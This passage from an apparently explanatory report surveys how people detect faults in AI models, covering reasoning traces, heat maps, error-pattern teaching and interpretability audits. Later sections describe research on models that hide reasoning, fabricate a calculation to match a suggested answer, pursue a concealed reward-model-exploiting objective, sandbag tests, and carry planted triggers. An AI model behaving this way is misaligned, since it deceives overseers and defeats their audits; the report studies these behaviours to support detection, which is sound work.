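The study gives a stronger reason not to choose a format by asking people what helped them. Participants said 83 per cent of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full trace, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards to justify the AI's answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from another experiment, which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people recovered from its error 47.5 per cent of the time with an explanation written by a language model and 27.5 per cent of the time with only the prediction. With explanations, they also agreed more often with the AI's correct predictions, but they still failed to correct more than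 half of its errors.

The difference may depend on whether readers can check the steps themselves. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and a university student can check each step of a school maths problem, but Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants could not solve. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. A designer should therefore find out whether the intended readers can check a typical step before working on its layout. Readers who can't will need evidence or a more expert colleague.

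### Flagging doubtful steps

Software can also look for errors first and mark doubtful steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that does this for traces with dozens of steps or more. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The display marks doubtful steps in red, along with later steps that depend on them.

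One participant, a mathematics student, read a model's 97-step trace of a calculation by starting at the final answer, which had a red outline to show that it depended on an earlier error. She followed the red lines back to a subtraction where the trace described borrowing from the thousands column but left the digit there unchanged. This is a good way to read a long trace because it skips the mistakes that had no effect on the answer.

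In a test on 13 traces, the system found about 80 per cent of the wrong steps, but about 69 per cent of the steps it flagged were sound. At those rates, a trace with ten wrong steps would have about 26 flags, 18 of them false. Simply asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong found fewer errors (66 per cent), but a smaller share of its flags were false (57 per cent). Chen and colleagues preferred to find more errors because a reader can dismiss a false flag faster than they can search a whole trace for an unflagged error. This makes sense for a developer studying one important failure, but a clerk who met 18 false flags in every trace would probably start ignoring the flags.

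Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they found more errors than they would have by reading the text. Some also couldn't follow the links between steps when there were many of them. The same problem led Felder and colleagues to abandon their graph. Showing only the links into and out of the step the reader has selected is a partial remedy.

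Each flag should come with the reason for it. In ReasonDiag, clicking a red step shows the evidence for and against a factual claim, or the premises of a faulty inference. The reader can then check the flag instead of trusting it. The system misses one wrong step in five, so an unflagged step may also be wrong.

### The trace and the process behind it

A wrong step in a written trace may not be the cause of the model's answer, because the trace need not be the process that produced it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, although the training traces were all valid. A model can therefore write a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The paper notes that useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the model,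 and that it did not measure whether the traces were faithful to that reasoning.

A trace can also leave out what drove the answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers gave reasoning models hints that changed their answers, and the models mentioned those hints only a minority of the time. The trace for the pump invoice similarly omits the file type, which drove the answer. Everything in the trace is true, so a graph or a flag would have no wrong step to expose.

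A developer who finds a wrong step can test whether it mattered by correcting it and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the fault is probably somewhere else. If the trace contains no wrong step, the developer has to examine the model's internals or vary the input, for example by giving the model a scan of the same invoice.

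## Helping analysts find faults they have not been told about

A developer will think to test the invoice model on a scan of a digital invoice only if they already suspect that it depends on file type. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that researchers often already knew about or suspected the spurious signals that explanations exposed. The team tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for, and found little evidence that they do.

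### Training models to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

The team trained image models for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. Before training, they added a spurious signal to the images of one class, so that a model could recognise the class from the signal alone. In one version of the hand task, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a pattern of vertical stripes or blurred the background.

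To check that a model had learned this shortcut, the team calculated a *spurious score*. They took images without the signal that the model had placed in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the class linked with it:

spurious score = images that move to the linked class / images tested

They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Suppose a developer takes 200 paper scans that the invoice model holds and replaces each with a clean digital file of the same invoice. If the model now approves 180 of them, its score for file type is 0.9 and it counts as spurious. If it approves 15, the score is 0.075, which is below the 0.1 limit for a normal model.

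The score depends only on the model's outputs, so it requires no explanation of the model. A developer who suspects a particular signal and can add it to real cases will therefore get a clearer answer from this test than from a heat map. Explanations would be most useful for suggesting which signals to test.

### Three ways to compare heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four feature attribution methods by comparing pairs of heat maps, using a standard measure of visual similarity that gives 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

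The *known spurious signal detection measure* shows how closely a faulty model's map of an image containing the signal matches an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value means that the map points to the fault.

The *cause-for-concern measure* applies when an analyst has only ordinary images. It measures how similar the faulty model's map of an image without the signal is to a sound model's map of the same image. A high value is bad because it means the faulty model looks normal.

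The *false alarm measure* compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the signal. If the maps look alike, the sound model can seem to depend on the signal. A second version compares the sound model's map with the ideal map for the faulty model. High values are bad in both versions.

These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
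|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, second version | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the model depended on it. Guided Backprop did this best, but it also had the highest values on the other three measures. Earlier research found that maps from methods of this kind hardly change when the network's upper layers change, so the maps may reveal more about the image than about what the model has learned.

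The false alarms are the clearest problem. With the simple gradient method, the faulty model's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map, compared with 0.56 for the sound model's maps. For dog breeds, the sound model's maps were closer to the ideal, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted on a photograph of a dog would have no good reason to conclude that the model relied on it.

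The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Yet for three of the four methods the values are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule, so the faulty model's maps of ordinary images did differ from the sound model's. That difference would rarely help an analyst, who usually has no sound copy of the model to compare with. It may not point to the tag either, since the tag isn't in the image. Comparing two sound models trained from different starting points would show how much of the difference is unrelated to the fault.

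The heat maps failed to reveal the blurred-background signal even when it was in the image. On hand X-rays, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The spurious score works as well for a blur as for a tag, but only if someone thinks to test for that signal.

### Choosing what to inspect

Concept scores have a similar limitation, because somebody has to choose the concepts. The team first used six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect when judging bone age, and the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models. When the team added the tag or stripe as a concept, the scores showed that the faulty model relied on it, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps. The scores did not reveal the blur, even when the team tested for it.

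Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it picked out the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and didn't work for the stripe or the blur.

Influential training examples could expose the tag if the analyst started from a tagged image, because many of the top-ranked training images would also have the tag. But an analyst who didn't know about the tag might notice only that the examples came from the right class. The share of top-ranked examples from the right class is a common measure of how good such explanations are, but it was higher when the model was faulty.

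An analyst who doesn't know the signal may also never open a case that contains it. If a share r of cases contain the signal and the analyst inspects n cases at random, then

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of X-rays carry a tag, an analyst who inspects 30 maps has a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one with the tag, and needs to inspect 114 for a 90 per cent chance. Auditors looking for hidden behaviours in language models have the same problem when only a rare input triggers the behaviour. Digital invoices, however, are common, so the developer would see the signal almost at once but would still have to recognise it as a fault.

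### What 200 users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether dog-breed models were ready for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The team explicitly warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. People saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad, concept scores, influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. The table gives their median ratings.

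| What people saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No kind of explanation led people to clearly reject the faulty model unless they had been warned, and even then only concept scores did. This may be because a concept score names the signal, whereas the reader of a heat map has to work out what a bright patch means.

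The warning appears mostly to have made people who saw concept scores more suspicious of both models. It lowered their median rating from 3 to 2 for the faulty model and from 4 to 3 for the sound one, so the gap stayed at one point. In Langer and colleagues' terms, the warning seems to have changed people's response bias more than their sensitivity, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. A designer who tested the warning only on faulty models would have mistaken the lower ratings for better detection.

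Among people who had not been warned, those who saw heat maps or concept scores still rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations may have caused some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

People can also see that a heat map is absurd and carry on as before. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs, and showed most participants a model's prediction to help them. The predictions all came from the same fairly accurate model, but the heat maps shown with them differed. Some were genuine, some came from a second model trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, and some highlighted random patches near the edge of the picture.

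| What people saw | Average error in years | How easy to understand and reasonable the explanation seemed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and genuine map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and map from the faulty model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The bad maps did not significantly change how closely people followed the predictions, even when the predictions were inaccurate. Highlights on a wall should have alarmed people if they read heat maps by projecting their own judgement onto them. Some participants did notice the highlights, and one called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had recognised faces poorly, but followed its predictions because the ages sounded about right.

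That second participant's decision was reasonable, because the predictions came from a good model and following them made people's guesses more accurate. Someone guessing an age can ignore a strange explanation if the answer looks plausible, but someone checking the model should report it. A separate button for "answer looks right, explanation looks wrong" could make reporting easier. Chu and colleagues gave people nowhere to record this until the survey at the end.

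### Professionals and planted data problems

Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The experiment measured how accurately the surgeons diagnosed patients, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a fault in the AI.

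Data scientists are closer to the developer in the invoice example. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into an exercise for 11 others at a large technology company. Each of the 11 received a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a model that shows the effect of each feature as a separate curve, and the other five used SHAP charts.

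| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Changed the age to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included the same education data twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
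| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work well on current data | 10 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Participants did well on the last two problems, where the wording of the question hinted at a problem. For the four problems planted in the data, they succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as success. The questions also directed them to the right feature, for instance by asking about the relationship between age and income.

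The charts showed a sign of the first problem, a sharp jump in predicted income at age 38. One participant saw it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average incomes in the data, found that they agreed with the SHAP chart, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the planted values were in both the data and the model, so the two were bound to agree. To detect the fault, an analyst would need an outside source, such as a census table, or would have to ask why so many people in the data are exactly 38.

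Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Few in either group mentioned a specific suspicion. More experienced participants were less likely to accept the false charts. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

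The jump was already on these data scientists' screens, so a new heat map would have done little for them. They needed a reason to treat the jump as a problem. A display could give them one by requiring them to enter a cause for each unusual feature in a chart, with "cannot explain" as an acceptable answer. Kaur and colleagues did not test this, but it would have turned the first participant's passing remark, "not sure why", into a recorded finding.

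### Teaching people where a model fails

Another approach is to find out where a model tends to fail and teach analysts to recognise those cases. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined why an earlier attempt to do this had not worked for a language model. They propose two measures for choosing which patterns to teach:

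coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its correct answers in the group

High coverage means the pattern accounts for many of the model's errors, and a high error ratio means a case matching the pattern deserves suspicion. Suppose the invoice model handles 3,000 invoices and gets 60 wrong.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
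|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital file | 54 | 1,946 | 90% | 0.03 |
| Second bill for the same delivery | 40 | 20 | 67% | 2.0 |

A developer and a clerk need different descriptions of the same fault. "Digital file" is the better diagnosis for the developer because it names the signal the model learned, but clerks using it as a warning would have to check 2,000 invoices. With "second bill for the same delivery" as the warning, they would check only 60 and catch two-thirds of the errors.

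Useful error patterns may be scarcer in better models. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems by the skill each one required and looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one in three wrong. Five such groups accounted for 37.6 per cent of the errors made by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. For the stronger GPT-4o, they found one group, which accounted for 11.2 per cent of its errors. Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more, but someone who learned only that one pattern would not be warned about most of GPT-4o's errors.

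Automatic methods also have trouble describing the patterns. The team had a language model rate how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The clustering method from the earlier study scored 3.25 at best. Simply giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored higher, up to about 4.5.

In the earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), people answered general knowledge and academic questions with help from a language model. Teaching them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses did not make their answers more accurate. Stringham and colleagues reused the questions and descriptions, but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants made this decision better, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations, p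 = 0.0009).

Both results can be true. A person who realises that a model is likely to be wrong about a question may still not know the answer. An analyst who only has to flag doubtful cases doesn't need to know the answer, so the newer measure is closer to detection. It isn't quite the same, because participants judged types of question and never looked for an error in a particular answer.

The study was also small, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They answered the same 20 questions before and after the teaching. No comparison group answered the questions twice without being taught, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about them a second time.

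### Faults missing from the list

A list of known faults could draw analysts' attention away from faults that aren't on it, because people who are looking for one thing often miss another, as in research on inattentional blindness. For example, a clerk who has learned to check for repeat bills might pay less attention to a changed bank account number.

Some of the results from Stringham and colleagues are consistent with this. People got better overall at predicting when the model would fail, but they got much worse on some subjects.

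| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned global facts and elementary mathematics, but none of the three subjects on which people's predictions got worse. People seem to have applied the closest description. They had learned that the model did well on sociology questions, and may have assumed that moral scenarios were similar. The number of answers correctly predicting that the model would fail on moral scenarios fell from 16 before the teaching to 3 afterwards. When a question matched none of the descriptions, people recognised this 63 per cent of the time.

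This is evidence that a list can mislead people about cases it doesn't cover, but it doesn't directly test the concern about attention. The moral scenarios result probably came from a description of what the model did well, not from a list of faults. The numbers for single subjects are also small. To test the concern, an experimenter could seed two faults, tell half the analysts about the first, and compare how often each half found the second.

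In the meantime, a designer can limit the harm. A list of weaknesses should include cases that look similar but don't fit the pattern, because people wrongly applied the descriptions to neighbouring subjects. Descriptions of strengths need even more care, since a clerk who reads "reliable on standard orders" may stop checking those orders. It may also help if analysts review some cases before they see the list, or if one analyst works without it.

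### Grouping explanations across cases

Grouping similar explanations could show whether a model treats many cases the same way, and might also expose faults that nobody thought to list. *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Deng, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents HILAD, a system that groups similar explanations for models that detect anomalies in sensor readings.

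A model of this kind can be right for the wrong reason. In one example, it correctly called a sequence of readings anomalous, but the heat map highlighted a stretch in which nothing was wrong. To find out how common this was, HILAD groups sequences that are similar in two ways, in their readings and in the parts that the heat map highlights. It gives both equal weight:

distance = 0.5 × difference in readings + 0.5 × difference in heat maps

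The analyst sees one summary picture for each group and marks some of the groups "correct" or "spurious". The system then estimates a score for each unmarked group from its neighbours, giving more weight to the closer ones. If a group has one neighbour marked spurious (1) with a weight of 0.6 and one marked correct (0) with a weight of 0.2, its score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The analyst can sort the groups by this score and check the most suspicious first.

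Fifteen graduate students used HILAD on readings from a Mars rover and on simulated readings from equipment that removes carbon dioxide from a spacecraft's air. HILAD then retrained each model after adding noise to the parts of the data that the students had marked as spurious. For the rover data, the retrained models did significantly better on all four classification measures than models retrained by automatic methods. They also did better than models retrained from the group labels alone, without the students' corrections to individual sequences. Some sequences evidently didn't belong in their groups, so analysts need to be able to open a group and correct individual sequences.

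This is only indirect evidence that grouping helps people find unknown faults. Deng and colleagues had already trained the students to recognise spurious attention and tested them on it, so the students knew what kind of fault to expect. The main results concern the retrained models, not how many faults the students found. No group worked from single explanations alone, so we can't tell how much the grouping added.

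It is still worth trying, because a pattern across many charts is harder to dismiss than the short bar beside "already paid" on the pump invoice's chart. A summary of 1,400 approvals might show that file type had the longest bar in nearly all of them, and that "already paid" had a short bar even on the 40 invoices where the field was set to yes. The developer would not have to suspect either feature beforehand. Grouping also helps with rare signals if the tagged 2 per cent of X-rays end up in their own group. This depends on the heat maps highlighting the tag, and they probably would not highlight a blur.

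### Comparing an anomaly with a normal case

An analyst can also compare an unusual case with a normal one. Sipple and Youssef (2022) propose this in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, for technicians who look after thousands of devices. They argue from psychology that people classify new things by comparing them with remembered examples, and that people understand an explanation better when it shows why one thing happened instead of another.

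Their method starts with a model that scores each set of readings from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal). It collects past readings with scores close to 1 and groups them, so that every normal way of operating, such as heating and cooling, has some examples. For each anomaly, it finds the nearest of these examples and uses Integrated Gradients to divide the blame among the measurements:

blame = (normal value − anomalous value) × average slope of the score

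The slope is how quickly the score rises with that measurement along a straight path from the anomaly to the normal example. The blame for all the measurements adds up to the difference between the anomaly's score and the normal example's score. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) had already assigned blame by comparing an anomaly with the nearest normal point. The 2022 method adds the grouping. Without it, a rare but normal way of operating might have no example.

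The choice of comparison example changes the explanation. If a ventilation unit is blowing too much air, its temperature may look wrong when it is compared with a unit that is heating, while its airflow may look wrong when it is compared with one that is cooling. In the hospital tag experiments, Integrated Gradients compared each X-ray with a plain image, usually black, which does not show an analyst what a normal X-ray looks like.

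Sipple and Youssef tested the method on a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor and an aircraft with a failing fuel pump. Technicians had marked which measurements were relevant to each fault. The error is the average difference between the blame a method assigned to each measurement and the blame it should have assigned.

| Fault | Measurements | Nearest normal case, with Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
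|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation unit | 12 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Aircraft | 16 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

The new method did best on both, but these percentages make it look more precise than it was, because they are averages over all the measurements, including many that deserved no blame. For the ventilation unit, an average error of 7.5 per cent over 12 measurements adds up to 90 per cent. That total counts misplaced blame twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so if the total blame was close to 100 per cent, about 45 per cent of it was in the wrong place. Some of this may be harmless, because the technicians' labels divided the blame equally among the relevant measurements, and the method may have just favoured one of them.

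No analysts used the display in the test, and Sipple and Youssef say that the value of the normal example still needs evaluation. A technician who sees a fuel pressure of 105 psi beside a normal value of 70 would at least know that the reading is too high, which a bar labelled "fuel pressure" doesn't show.

A detector would probably not flag the pump invoice, so the method would not start with it, but the side-by-side display could still help. If the accounts system always showed the most similar past invoice, the clerk would probably see the original bill for the same pump parts, with the same amount and delivery date but a different invoice number. The clerk would not need to suspect a repeat bill beforehand or know anything about how the model works.

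## Presenting the internals of a language model to auditors

If the invoice model were a language model, its written reasoning might omit both the file type and the earlier payment. The developer could then look for the fault in the network's internal activity. *Auditing* means investigating a whole model for hidden or unintended behaviour, rather than checking single outputs. The internal activity is long lists of numbers, so an auditor needs software to make it readable. Each step of that process loses information, and some steps can introduce patterns that the original model doesn't have.

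### Turning activity into features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each number usually plays a part in several unrelated concepts, so an auditor learns little by reading the numbers one at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that translates these numbers into *features*, which are recurring patterns that people can label, such as one for the state of Texas.

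The team trains a second network to imitate part of each layer. The imitation of a layer's output is a sum over the active features in that layer and earlier ones:

imitated output = (activity of feature 1 × its direction) + (activity of feature 2 × its direction) + …

A feature's activity is how strongly it responds to the current text, and its direction is a fixed list of numbers that the feature adds to the output. Training penalises the second network for differing from the original and for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

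The imitation is imperfect, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku. In a smaller test model, replacing the original layers with the imitation gave the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the team therefore adds the missing activity back as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. The output then matches exactly, but auditors can miss an anomaly that lies in the error nodes. For example, Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had led to the refusal.

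The imitation can also invent an anomaly, because it may produce the right activity by a different route from the original model.

Features may also be narrower than an auditor expects. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. An auditor who suppresses one feature to test for a bias and sees no change may have missed others that have the same effect.

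### Checking the labels

People who label a feature look at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Labelling is easiest when the feature responds to a particular word, and hardest for the abstract features in a model's middle layers. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from software-written labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

They could check their labels unusually well for arithmetic, because they could test each feature on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. These tests showed that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone. For instance, they had thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be much worse for less precise concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

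Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels more directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using labels that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. They also changed the neurons' activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the concepts in their labels. Newer displays that show features may have better labels, since features are usually easier to label than neurons, but the same two checks apply to them.

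A wrong label can hide an anomaly or raise a false alarm. If the feature for digital files were labelled "formal document", the developer of the invoice model might think its influence on approvals was harmless. If a feature that responds to any mention of a bank were labelled "fraud", the developer might investigate a fault that doesn't exist. Anthropic's interface shows texts that activate a feature weakly as well as those that activate it most, which helps to reveal labels that are too narrow. It would also help if auditors could enter their own texts, such as a crisp paper scan to test the label "digital document".

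### Drawing and pruning the graph

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the output. For that, the team draws an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Its edges show the direct influence of one node on another:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". It also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. To test the longer path in the original model, the team suppressed the "Texas" features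 and activated "California" features. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so software removes the least influential parts. It scores each node by adding up the strengths of all its paths to the output. Each edge is expressed as a share of the next node's total input, and a path's strength is the product of its edges. For example, if "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 60 per cent of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If "Texas" also has a direct edge to the output with a strength of 0.1, its score is 0.4.

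The default pruning settings typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges, and the pruned graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one short prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
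|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The team chose the default by hand and describes the choice as arbitrary. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

Pruning is especially risky when the fault is that a model fails to use a relevant fact. A pruned graph of the invoice model, for example, would probably leave out the "already paid" node because it has too little influence. An interface could let auditors pin the facts that ought to matter, so that those facts stay on the screen however little influence they have.

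People then group the remaining nodes by hand. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the team merged the three features into one box. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed. A group is easier to read than its members, but it can hide an odd feature. For example, the group for the basketball player Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

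Some causes are missing from the graph even before pruning, because the method doesn't explain *attention*, the process by which a model moves information from one part of a text to another. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the position of option B but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

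The default graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can cause an error. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so it may make up an answer when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. The default graph would not show that the "can't answer" features should have been active. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

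### How long it takes and how often it works

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though confirming it with experiments can take longer. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, an expert would need four to eight hours for each satisfying explanation. These are the researchers' impressions of their own tool, and a new user would also have to learn the interface. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

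One of the successes shows what a graph can add to a reasoning trace. The team gave Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate, and told it what answer a person had got by hand. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the person's answer to find an intermediate result that would fit. When the team changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. However, the researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find, so the example doesn't show that an auditor without that idea would have noticed the backwards reasoning.

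Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would very likely miss processes that matter for safety in an audit. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, and graphs would reveal the fault a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8), or about 16 per cent.

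### An audit of a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a fault in a whole model. The team first trained a language model on invented documents about the mistakes of *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. These mistakes included giving high scores to recipes with chocolate or to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the mistakes, and it began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. The planted objective was therefore the general one of producing whatever reward models score highly. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these mistakes, so auditors could not find the objective just by asking.

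Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. Their methods included examining features, writing prompts to draw out unusual behaviour, and searching the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

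This shows that people can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about how much the features helped. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the reward models' mistakes, so a text search could have led them to the objective. Even if access made no difference and one team failed by chance, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with restricted access. With three successes out of four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Every team examined the same faulty model, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. To measure how much features help, researchers would need many teams with the same access to everything else, and would show the features to only some of them.

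*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges similar limits in an audit of ten models, some of which their developers had trained to underperform on tests. Only one team tried to identify the underperforming models, and it could not repeat the search once it knew which they were, so the researchers could not estimate detection rates. They see such exercises as a way to learn how methods fail.

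Lindsey and colleagues later studied the model with the hidden objective, knowing what the objective was. They found a feature that represented the reward models' mistakes. It was active in all 100 short texts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one without that formatting. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance that the model would add a verse about its own poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. An auditor who didn't know the objective could make the same comparison and look for features that become active in every conversation.

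### Planted triggers in image models

An earlier experiment measured success with many more people. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which caused a particular wrong label. Four triggers were small patches (such as a smiley face), four were visual styles (such as wood grain), and four were everyday objects. A photograph containing a fork, for example, might get the label "cicada".

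The team used nine methods to generate or select pictures meant to resemble the triggers. None of the methods needed photographs known to contain a trigger. For each trigger, participants looked at the pictures and guessed the trigger from eight options. The team split the 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine.

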